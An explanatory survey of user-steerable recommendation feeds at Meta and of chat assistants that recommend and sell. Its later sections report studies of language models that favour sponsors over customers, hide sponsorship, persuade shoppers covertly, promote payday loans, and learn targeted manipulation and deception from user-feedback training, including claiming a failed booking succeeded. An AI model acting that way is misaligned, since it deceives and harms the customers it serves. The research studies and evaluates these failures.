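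Threads, Meta's text-based network, followed with Dear Algo on 11 February 2026. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user writes a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and then a request, and the feed adjusts for three days. Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. The feature launched first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

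Facebook, too, lets users describe their interests in their own words, and Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, dates Meta's announcement to 13 October 2026, and Bell (2026), in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, reported the launch the same day.

Such a control can respond quickly to a request and still fail because the platform has mislabelled a video. In an early test described in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" as a topic. The next time they opened Reels, the first clip was tagged "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing.

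### From a sentence to a query

Dear Algo has to turn a loosely worded post into something a retrieval system can run. The paper *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented request for more women's basketball analysis but fewer score spoilers.

1. A language model splits the request into separate wishes. Two are positive (women's basketball and analysis) and one is negative (score spoilers).
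2. The system matches each wish to a tag in a fixed vocabulary that describes posts. This is a form of grounding, because the query can then refer only to tags that exist.
3. A planner combines the tags into a Boolean query, which uses AND, OR and NOT: women's basketball AND analysis AND NOT score spoilers.
4. Meta's ordinary retrieval service finds posts that satisfy the query. It can run the same query on new posts later without repeating the first three steps.
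5. A language model may rerank a limited number of the results. The remaining posts then compete in the usual feed ranking.

If the wishes don't form a valid query, the system does nothing or uses its existing fallback. The next table applies the query to four imaginary posts.

| Post | Tags | Satisfies the query |
|---|---|---|
| Study of a team's defence, no score | Women's basketball, analysis | Yes |
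| The same study with last night's score | Women's basketball, analysis, score spoilers | No |
| The same study with the score, but the spoiler tag is missing | Women's basketball, analysis | Yes |
| News of a player's injury | Women's basketball | No |

The user asked for fewer spoilers, but the query is stricter and excludes every post tagged as one. It still lets through any spoiler that the tagging missed. It also drops the injury news, which a fan of women's basketball might well have liked.

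In an offline test with 72 requests, the full system found an average of 7.7 good posts for every 20 slots. Searching with the user's exact words found 5.6, and searching with a language model's rewording found 6.6. A separate language model judged which posts were good.

### How relevant the posts are

Because so much depends on this judge, Wang and colleagues had people check it on a sample of 300 pairs of a public request and a post from July 2026. Of these pairs, 296 contained enough information to assess. The judge had called 89 of these posts relevant. Human raters agreed on 84 (94 percent) and called the other five partly relevant.

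A gate that admitted only the posts the judge calls relevant would therefore make few bad mistakes, but it would also reject good posts. Of the 176 posts in the sample that raters considered relevant, it would have admitted 84. The sample exaggerates the loss because the researchers deliberately included many doubtful cases. Weighting each group by its real size raises the share of relevant posts admitted to roughly three-quarters.

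The human ratings behind the 94 percent estimate are less reliable than they appear. Two raters gave the same post the same label only 67.7 percent of the time. Their kappa was 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An additional rater had to settle 178 disagreements. When Wang and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for strict and lenient raters, the estimate fell from 94 to 88 percent. They also chose their main measure of success after seeing some of the labels.

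The 94 percent figure also applies to the strict gate, not to what people saw on Threads. In a live experiment, the judge rated 65.6 percent of the posts shown for requests as relevant and 4.8 percent as irrelevant. With language-model reranking, the figures were 67.8 and 2.8 percent. Most of the rest were partly relevant. The reranked version also put forward far fewer posts, so some of its advantage may come from stricter selection. When the researchers compared posts from the same session, the reduction in irrelevant posts nearly disappeared.

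### Why higher usage proves little

People used Threads more after making a Dear Algo request. Wang and colleagues compared the number of sessions in the weeks before and after the request, leaving out the day of the request.

| How the person made the request | Users | Change in sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a public post | 40,376 | +6.36% |
| Reposted someone else's request | 47,412 | +4.15% |
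| Added a private request | 43,608 | +8.61% |

The rise could have happened without the feature. A basketball fan is likely to ask for basketball when the playoffs begin, and would open Threads more often then anyway. People may also discover the feature when they are already using Threads more than usual. The study had no comparison group whose requests were ignored, so it can't separate these explanations from an effect of the new feed.

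Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose the right experiment, which would randomly choose which requests to store. They would judge it mainly by whether people got what they asked for, and secondarily by usage. That order is sensible because someone who asks for less politics and gets it might reasonably spend less time on Threads.

### An editable list of interests

A Dear Algo request expires after a few days, but Your Algorithm keeps a lasting list of interests. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system it uses. A language model reads a person's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "painting" or "reality TV". The system shows an inferred interest only if it finds at least three events in the person's history that support it. This requirement made the list more accurate but less complete. Precision against a reference list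 rose from 69.9 to 77.4 percent, while the share of reference interests that remained fell from 46.2 to 28.7 percent.

In a review of 7,261 displayed interests, 393 users rated about 88.5 percent as accurate. In 41 percent of rejections, the user had viewed the content without being personally interested in it. In 29 percent the interest had been temporary, and in 21 percent the user had no personal interest. The rejected inferences had often described users' behaviour correctly but got their interests wrong. Users can correct such errors with one tap, while more viewing data might not.

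CLEAR stores the user's edits separately from the inferred list, and the edits take precedence until the user changes them. If someone deletes reality TV and later watches an episode, the language model can't put it back on the list. An interest the user adds doesn't need three supporting events, because someone who wants to take up painting may never have watched a painting video. Meta's content rules still apply to these additions, and the app shows an error if it refuses one.

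An edit to the list means little unless the feed changes too. After someone adds painting, the system acts on it in several places:

- It searches for painting videos, using the words themselves, similar videos and, where they exist, the person's past views.
- It temporarily raises those videos' ranking scores, because they have no record of engagement from this person to compete with.
- It can reserve a few places near the top of the feed for them.
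- It counts how many painting videos the person has seen lately, including ones that the ordinary recommender chose. A high count makes the system promote fewer, and as the count fades, it looks for more.

The last step keeps a single request from taking over the feed. In a six-day randomised test, faster and better-calibrated counting led to a 15.4 percent drop in Meta's measure of days when an interest flooded the feed.

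### Does the feed respond?

Among people who viewed more than ten videos after adding new interests, the average user received at least one matching video for 79.6 percent of those interests on the day they added them. A separate language model, given the videos as input, classified 87.2 percent of those shown for a requested interest as on topic.

Some matching videos would have appeared anyway, since people often ask for things they already watch. To measure how much the system contributed, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions with progressively more of it switched off.

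| Part removed, in this order | Further loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Higher ranking scores for added interests | 8.7 points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted topics | No measurable change |
| Dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All of the above | 33.5 points |

This randomised comparison is much stronger evidence than the rise in usage on Threads. It shows that the feed responds to requests because Meta built it to do so. The figure for each part depends on the order in which engineers removed the parts. Higher ranking scores might look more important if engineers removed them last, when no reserved places remained to deliver the videos instead. The experiment defined a match slightly more narrowly than the 79.6 percent figure does, but together the figures suggest that nearly half of new interests would have received a matching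 video without any of these parts.

Removing a topic is harder than adding one. Instagram already filtered out videos from the clusters it associated with a removed interest. In another randomised test, Guo and colleagues also lowered the ranking of ordinary recommendations that resembled the removed topic. This cut the share of removed interests that reappeared by 11.8 percent on the same day and by 24.0 percent after four weeks. These are relative reductions, so if 30 percent of removed interests had been coming back on the first day, the new share would be about 26 percent. Meta doesn't publish the starting share, so outsiders can't tell how often a removed topic still returns.

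### More likes, less viewing time

Guo and colleagues also compared how people received requested and other recommendations on Reels. Everyone in the comparison had added at least one interest.

| Measure | Matching a requested interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Views that led to a like | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 points higher | – |
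| Average dwell time | 10% lower | – |

In explicit feedback, 87 percent of taps on content controls were positive for requested videos, compared with 75 percent for other videos. But people skipped requested videos slightly more often and spent less time on them, so which set did better depends on what the platform measures.

Suppose people watch other recommended videos for 10 seconds on average, and so watch requested ones for 9. Every 1,000 views of requested videos would then bring 16.5 more likes and 1,000 fewer seconds of viewing. A formula that adds up likes and seconds would favour the requested videos only if a like were worth more than about 61 seconds. If a platform trained a generator mainly on watch time, as Kuaishou did with OneRec-V2, the generator could learn to show fewer of the videos that people had asked for and liked.

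The comparison is descriptive, however, because Meta did not randomly decide which videos to show as requested, so the two sets may differ in other ways. Videos about painting might be shorter than the average Reel, which would lower dwell time even if people enjoyed them more. Recommendations for a new interest are also based on little history, so they may suit the topic but not the person. Someone who has just asked for painting videos may press "like" partly to confirm the request. The figures show that likes can be higher while dwell time is lower for the same group of people, but they can't show whether honouring requests makes people more satisfied or reduces total viewing time on Instagram.

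Requested recommendations did better when compared with search, another way for people to say what they want. They got 1.9 times as many likes per view and 26 percent more dwell time than videos people opened through Instagram's search. This comparison is also uneven, since someone searching may want one particular video and leave the others quickly.

### Fewer dislikes in a live test

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe another Meta system, which turns people's feedback into a written profile of likes and dislikes. A small language model then scores how well each candidate post matches the profile, with negative scores for posts that match a dislike. The system removes posts whose score falls below a threshold and orders the rest by

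final score = α × match with profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Say a user has asked for more guitar and less gossip.

| Post | Match | Predicted engagement | Final score, α = 0.3 | Final score, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar lesson | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Comedy sketch | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Gossip | −0.8 | 0.9 | Removed | Removed |

The gossip disappears however engaging it is, while the guitar lesson beats the comedy only if the company sets α high enough.

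The platform's older predictions of which posts people would ask to see less of were almost useless for identifying posts that matched a user's stated wishes. The 90th percentile of these predictions was 0.208 for matching posts and 0.199 for the rest, so if anything, the older model predicted slightly more complaints about the posts people had asked for. The new model agreed with human labels on 95.8 percent of 1,029 test examples, but matching posts are rare, and it still missed about a quarter of them.

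The live test ran for several months with adults in the United States and Canada. It tested suggested feedback buttons, which a language model wrote for each post, but not typed or spoken requests. A third group saw the new buttons without the system that acts on them.

| Measure | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
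| Consumption of new interests | −0.03% (not significant) | +0.16% |

Dislikes fell only when the feed acted on the feedback. They did not fall in the group that had only the new buttons, which suggests that the drop wasn't merely due to people pressing a new button instead of the old one. People also chose buttons written for each post over standard ones such as "spam" 76 percent of the time.

The gains in viewing and sales in earlier trials could have come from content that made people want more, but that would not easily explain a drop in dislikes. The changes are small, though, and Xu and colleagues point out that few people give explicit feedback. The feed stays much the same for everyone else.

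### Should an instruction bind?

Meta's systems differ in how they use what users tell them. CLEAR keeps an edit on the list until the user changes it, and Shape Your Feed removes posts that match a dislike. On Facebook, according to Trattner, Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals, but this leaves open what happens when a user's later behaviour conflicts with those instructions.

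Trattner, who researches news recommenders, describes a person whose friend is having tests for a serious illness. For two weeks the person reads everything about it. Then the results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. Trattner argues that when a user explicitly removes or pauses a topic, that choice should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, and that reading one related article shouldn't cancel it.

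An instruction can stop working when the system only weighs it against predicted interest. In the earlier example, the gossip clip scored 0.75 and the guitar lesson 0.65. Suppose the user removes gossip and the system subtracts 0.50 from its score, leaving 0.25. A celebrity trial then fills the news, the user watches several clips about it, and the predicted score for gossip rises to 1.20. Subtracting 0.50 now leaves 0.70, so gossip returns to the top even though the instruction hasn't changed.

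The case for weighing requests against behaviour starts from an argument by Carroll and colleagues that users will state only a small part of what they want, so the system must infer the rest. Someone who asks for painting videos, for example, probably doesn't want a feed of nothing else. This is a good reason to use behaviour where the user has said nothing, but a weaker reason to let it override something the user has said plainly.

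People also change their minds without visiting the settings. Someone who removes football after a bad season may want it back for the World Cup, and watching a match may be the only sign they give. But the same behaviour could be a lapse by someone who is trying to watch less, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of users with conflicting preferences. The system records the same view in both cases, but it could ask the user which applies. If it doesn't ask, keeping the removal too long means the user misses some football, which they can still search for, whereas letting it expire without notice defeats the purpose of the control.

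Misinterpreting an instruction is more serious when the instruction is binding. If a feed excludes "disaster videos" and its labels are poor, it might also hide a local flood warning. Wang and colleagues say systems like theirs need checks for this kind of collateral suppression. Trattner would limit the damage by leaving followed accounts and search untouched, and by having the app show users how it interpreted their request so they can correct it.

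Trattner accepts that a request to see less of something can remain one signal among others, as long as the app makes that clear. TikTok, for instance, tells users that its topic controls don't eliminate subjects entirely. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about removals and pauses. Trattner has the better argument there, because a person who presses "remove" has told the platform what it would otherwise have to guess. European law already requires some controls over recommendations, but a right to influence a feed doesn't guarantee that a removal will last.

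### How well systems follow a wish, and how well people state one

A binding instruction still fails if the system misunderstands it. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested this with films. A language model first wrote a profile of each user's taste. The researchers then added a sentence asking, for example, to see more mysteries or to avoid films in which a dog dies, and measured how the ranking of 100 films changed. Half of the films fitted the topic of the request. The tests covered 19 genres and 75 sensitive subjects, with ten users for each.

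When a language model scored the films, requests for more of a topic moved films on that topic up the ranking for 89 of the 94 subjects, but requests for less moved them down for only 76. The next table gives the average change in the chance that a film on the topic ranks above one that isn't. Under "less", a negative number means the request worked.

| Ranking method | User wants more | User wants less |
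|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Similarity between profile and film description | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |
| Language model, told which films fit the topic | +13.0 points | −16.8 points |

The similarity method ranked unwanted topics higher. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of war, even in "does not want to see war films", makes a profile's text more similar to descriptions of war films. The off-the-shelf model they used apparently captures the topic but not the negation. CTRL-Rec also compares lists of numbers, but it trains its networks on judgements of whether a film satisfies the request, which may reduce the problem. Dear Algo avoids the problem by turning the negative wish into an explicit NOT.

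The last row suggests that missing information also causes failures. The language model was given only each film's title and a short description, which rarely mention whether a dog dies. Asking it to avoid films in which a dog dies changed their ranking by just 0.1 points. Results were better with full information, which suggests that platforms could gain more from labelling their catalogues well than from interpreting requests in more sophisticated ways. Zhou and colleagues also left out 53 sensitive subjects because the model often refused or misinterpreted the instruction, so these averages exclude some of the topics that people most want to control.

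Templates or language models wrote all the requests in that test, so the test can't show whether real people ask for what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that people often leave out important details. One participant asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. After an interview with a language model, the description of the feed called for news that focused on the United States, included brief background and a link to a source, and avoided an alarmist tone. Popowski and colleagues call the difference between the request and the fuller description an articulation gap. People know roughly what they want but don't foresee the choices involved in designing a feed.

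In the experiment, 400 participants first described a feed without help. Half then answered a chatbot's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half wrote a second description after reading advice to consider the same things. A language model built a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky for each description, and participants compared their two feeds without knowing which description each was based on.

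Of the users who were interviewed, 48 percent preferred the feed the interview produced, 29 percent preferred the feed from their own description, and 23 percent were neutral. Among those who received only written advice, preferences split almost evenly. This suggests that the interview questions helped beyond giving users a second attempt and a reminder to be thorough. The benefit was greatest for people whose first description had left out their more specific tastes.

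Still, more than half of the interviewed participants didn't prefer the result. They were also paid for about 40 minutes, including the ratings, whereas someone on Threads may type only "more NBA news". A feed that treated those three words as everything the person wants would serve them badly, even if it followed the request exactly.

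## 2025 and 2026: chat assistants that recommend and sell

A chat assistant can ask what a customer wants and answer in prose. Someone who asks for a pan for one person under $30 may get two products, a comparison and a reason to prefer one of them. The assistant may write that the preferred pan is light, suits a small hob and pleases most reviewers, and any of these claims can be false. Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models*, give the example of an assistant that suggests a "PalmSky Beach Resort" that isn't in any database. They also warn that prose can persuade people to choose things they would otherwise have ignored, including high-margin products.

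### How ChatGPT picks products

OpenAI added shopping results to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to TechSpot, the company said at the time that it took no payment for placement and no commission on purchases. PPC Land reported that outside data providers largely determined the order in which merchants appeared.

OpenAI has since taken over more of that ranking. In OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page for users, the company lists what goes into the choice of products:

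- prices, descriptions and other data from merchants and data providers, along with other web content
- what the model would have answered before it searched
- OpenAI's safety standards and product rules

How much each factor matters depends on the request. If the user mentions a $30 budget, price counts for more. ChatGPT also uses what it remembers about the user, so someone who has said they dislike clowns may see no clown costumes for their dog. Once the user selects a product, ChatGPT ranks the merchants that sell it by factors such as availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant makes it.

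Some of the text shown with a product is less reliable than it looks. The model writes labels such as "Budget-friendly", which may only mean that reviewers often mention good value. The first price shown usually comes from the first merchant listed and may not be the lowest. OpenAI doesn't verify reviews or ratings. An outside analysis described by PPC Land found that after identifying products, ChatGPT ran a second search for ratings, prices and merchants, and didn't show users the sources from that search.

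In March 2026 OpenAI expanded the system merchants use to send it product data directly. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Target, Best Buy and Wayfair among the retailers using it, and products from Shopify's merchants are included automatically. Walmart went further and launched an app inside ChatGPT that takes users from the conversation into a Walmart environment with its own accounts, loyalty scheme and payments.

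*ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported that by September ChatGPT was drawing more of its picks from sources with such feeds. Direct data should make prices more accurate. It may also put a small shop without a feed at a disadvantage, even if nobody pays for placement. One version of OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* promises that results aren't "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships", while another promises only that they aren't ads. The broader promise is harder to assess, because supplying better data may get a merchant shown more often.

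### Keeping the prose to real products

The usual way to prevent invented products is to search the catalogue first and have the model write only about what the search finds. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built a book-shopping assistant this way:

1. A text encoder turned the title, author, genres and description of each of 5,495 e-books into a list of numbers.
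2. When a shopper described what they wanted, the language model wrote a search query, and the encoder converted that too.
3. The search returned the five books whose numbers were most similar to the query's.
4. The language model discussed those books with the shopper.

The writing model depends entirely on the search. Deldjoo and colleagues call the danger cascading errors, the same weakness as in the older cascade.

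Training can also help keep a model's suggestions within the catalogue. Zhu's *Toward Generative Recommender Systems with Large Language Models* (2026) combines imitation of past behaviour with preference tuning for this purpose. A program can then compare each name and price in the finished text with the catalogue's record. If the assistant writes that a saucepan costs $25 and the record lists $32, the program can correct the sentence or block it.

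These methods work better for names and prices than for the rest of the prose. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave models the details of two flights and detected no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers in any response. In the book experiment, however, descriptions of books the model had been told to promote contained outright fabrications 3 percentage points more often than descriptions of other books. Every book was real, so all of them would have passed a catalogue check. An assistant can also mislead without saying anything false, by praising one product at length and barely describing its rival.

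### Models told to favour a sponsor

Wu and colleagues tested what 23 language models do when a company's interest conflicts with the customer's. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, the instructions that an operator writes and the user doesn't see, the researchers suggested giving priority to airlines that paid the company commission. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

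Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The prompt suggested a priority but didn't require it, so the differences reflect how each model resolves the conflict by default. A model that follows the suggestion is aligned with the travel company, and the customer doesn't know the suggestion was made.

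To separate concern for the user from concern for the company, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission, then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the user's cost, and γ its sensitivity to the company's income. If the sponsored flight costs $1,200 and the other costs $700, the extra $500 is 10 percent of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but 0.25 percent for someone with $200,000. Raising the commission from 10 to 20 percent increases the company's income from $120 to $240.

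Most models recommended the sponsor less when the extra cost was a larger share of the user's wealth. They reacted less consistently to the commission, perhaps because many already recommended the sponsor so often that the rate had little room to rise. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the expensive one 21 percent of the time on average.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they left out its price 21 percent of the time on average and didn't disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 didn't disclose the sponsorship in about nine cases out of ten, but it almost always gave the price, so a check for false or missing prices would have found few problems.

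A company could instruct the model to consider only the customer's interests. This made most models choose the cheaper flight more often, though many were still far from always choosing it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended the sponsor more often, in many cases more than 90 percent of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.

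### Asking for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0 percent. When the user's message also asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1.0 percent and zero.

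The table presumably works because it puts the two prices side by side before the model recommends anything. This defence takes little effort, but users have to suspect that they need it, and an assistant designed to sell could have stronger instructions than the mild suggestion tested here.

It also can't help when the whole category is bad for the user. In another test, the user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The ten open models promoted these loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts come from a keyword search, which would also count a reply that warned against a lender by name. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put this error below 2 percent, but the sample is too small to show that. Even if all 30 labels were correct, the error rate could be nearly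 10 percent. The true promotion rate is probably still very high.

Maier and colleagues did not replicate every result. Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 brought up the sponsored alternative in 73 to 86 percent of cases when the user had already chosen a flight, but Maier and colleagues found a rate of 11 percent. The main finding, that many models recommend an expensive sponsored flight after a mild hint, is better supported than the exact rate for any one model and task.

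### What shoppers choose and what they notice

A biased recommendation matters only if people follow it. Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a book that they expected to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Because the selection was random, sponsored books should have suited readers no better than the rest, and unbiased advice would have led readers to choose one about 20 percent of the time.

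One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups used a chat assistant based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The last column shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
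|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade made a significant difference, but moving from search to chat did not by itself. The results were similar across all five models.

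The models praised sponsored books in almost every description and often linked the books to what the shopper had said. They also undersold the alternatives by adding caveats and keeping the descriptions short and flat. Shoppers were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the model was more discouraging about the others. The experiment didn't vary these tactics separately, so it can't establish that discouragement caused the choices. But it suggests that checking only what an assistant writes about the promoted product would miss much of the persuasion.

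The labels had less effect than regulators might hope. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent isn't statistically significant, though the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points. The labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little weaker than an ordinary randomised one. The low score for identifying promoted books is also ambiguous here, since people who saw the labels may have answered that the assistant wasn't biased because the promotion was disclosed.

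In an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people had difficulty detecting ads that a chatbot worked into its answers. Prompting the models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2 percent on some benchmarks, so ordinary performance tests would probably not reveal the ads either.

After choosing a book, the buyers could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created real conviction and that persuaded people valued their books as much as those who had chosen freely. But people chose between the book and the dollar straight after the conversation, while they were still persuaded. Most also preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so the choice is a crude test of whether the book suited them.

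When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive assistant and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest, but only about a third had wanted to keep their book, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. They may have regretted their choice or been annoyed at being manipulated. The stakes were low because all the books came from lists of readers' favourites, and an equally persuasive assistant could do more damage selling loans or laptops.

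An assistant can also steer people before it recommends anything, by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with simulated shoppers. If the assistant asks about size and finish but never about budget, an expensive copper pan may look like the best match for the customer's answers. The simulation can't show how real shoppers would react.

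### Ads outside the answer

The experiments all put the sponsor's interest inside the model's instructions, which OpenAI promises not to do. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026), but the company began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. By 31 August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes (*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). In September OpenAI opened them to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*, 2026). Google had already put ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in 2025.

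OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Ads are labeled and appear separately from the answer. Only adults on the free and cheapest paid tiers see them, and OpenAI says they can't appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

At the launch, OpenAI said it would first show the advertiser most relevant to the conversation. Its guidance for businesses, *Ads in ChatGPT*, now describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI doesn't publish the formula, but in the standard version each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

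| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic frying pan | $3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Copper pan set | $5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The frying pan wins and pays 2.5/0.9, or about $2.78. If the copper seller raises its bid to $6, its score rises to 3.0 and it wins instead, even though its relevance hasn't changed. Business weights therefore affect the ad slot, much as they affect feeds, and it is unclear whether they will stay confined to that slot.

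The available technical evidence supports OpenAI's account. EconoTimes describes a separate system that turns the conversation into search queries and uses its own language model to propose ads, so a delay in choosing an ad doesn't hold up the reply. An analysis of ChatGPT's web traffic, summarised by AI Beat (2026), found that ads arrive as separate objects in the same stream as the text. This design keeps ads out of the text of an answer, but it isn't proof that the answers are neutral. A company could train a model to favour advertisers, or to steer conversations towards subjects that sell, without changing the ad system.

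OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is weak evidence that the answers are independent of the ads, because people in the book experiment mostly failed to notice heavy bias. An outside study, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), examines who sees the ads, which is a different question from whether advertisers do better in the answers.

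Outsiders could test that by sending the same shopping requests many times from accounts with and without ads, and comparing how often advertisers' products appear in the answers. This test would miss a bias built into the model, because it would affect both kinds of account. To detect that bias, researchers would need to compare answers before and after a company starts advertising, and allow for businesses often buying ads when they launch a better product.

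In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a format that deliberately gives up the separation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how people who click an ad can then talk to the business's own agent. This is fairer than hiding promotion inside seemingly neutral advice, because the customer has chosen to talk to a seller. But in the book experiment, even in the condition closest to this format, which had a warning and labels, more than half of the shoppers still chose a sponsored book.

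### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In those experiments, the model had instructions to promote a product, but training can produce manipulation without such instructions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, because they gave better ratings to good news.

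Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Such targeting earns a higher reward. Suppose manipulation raises the chance of a good rating from 0.5 to 0.9 for those 2 percent and lowers it for the others. A model that manipulates only the 2 percent gains 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008, on its average rating and loses nothing, while one that manipulates everyone loses ratings overall. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

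Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out manipulative conversations. Both helped in some settings, but the manipulation became subtler in others. The users were simulated, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

A milder form of the problem reached a live product in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The A/B test had looked good because the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

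Training a shopping assistant on purchases would create the same incentive. If discouraging remarks about the alternatives lead more people to buy, training will reinforce those remarks, even if nobody at the company instructs the assistant to persuade.

### Grading a recommendation in prose

An assistant's written explanations have no single correct answer to score against because, as Deldjoo and colleagues point out, many different explanations can serve the same user equally well. The offline tests in earlier sections could check whether a model predicted the user's next item, and an A/B test can count purchases, but judging an explanation takes people or language models acting as judges. Deldjoo and colleagues propose testing whole conversations instead of single replies. A single reply can look fine even though it recommends a horror film to someone who said three messages earlier that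 they hate them. The proposed tests would cover several measures, such as relevance, factual accuracy, bias and respect for the user's autonomy. Deldjoo and colleagues argue for this approach but report no experiments.

Mehta (2026) tested a scheme of this kind in *HELM*. Human experts score an assistant from 1 to 5 on intent alignment, which has four parts, and on explanations, conversation, trust and fairness. The last column of the table gives the scores of a conventional recommender with template explanations.

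| Question | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the recommendation meet the stated requirements? | 4.21 | 3.78 | 3.42 |
| Does the system recognise unstated preferences? | 4.34 | 3.72 | 2.89 |
| Does it ask good questions when a request is unclear? | 4.02 | 3.54 | 2.78 |
| Does the recommendation help with the underlying goal? | 4.15 | 3.62 | 3.45 |

When asked for a thoughtful film for a rainy Sunday afternoon, GPT-4 inferred that the user wanted a slow pace and emotional depth. An accuracy test would not show such differences. The conventional system put the user's actual choice in its top ten 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 29.8 percent for GPT-4.

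The overall score is the geometric mean of the five dimension scores, so a very low score on one dimension pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. An assistant that scores 5 on four dimensions and 1 on trust would get 3.6 rather than 4.2.

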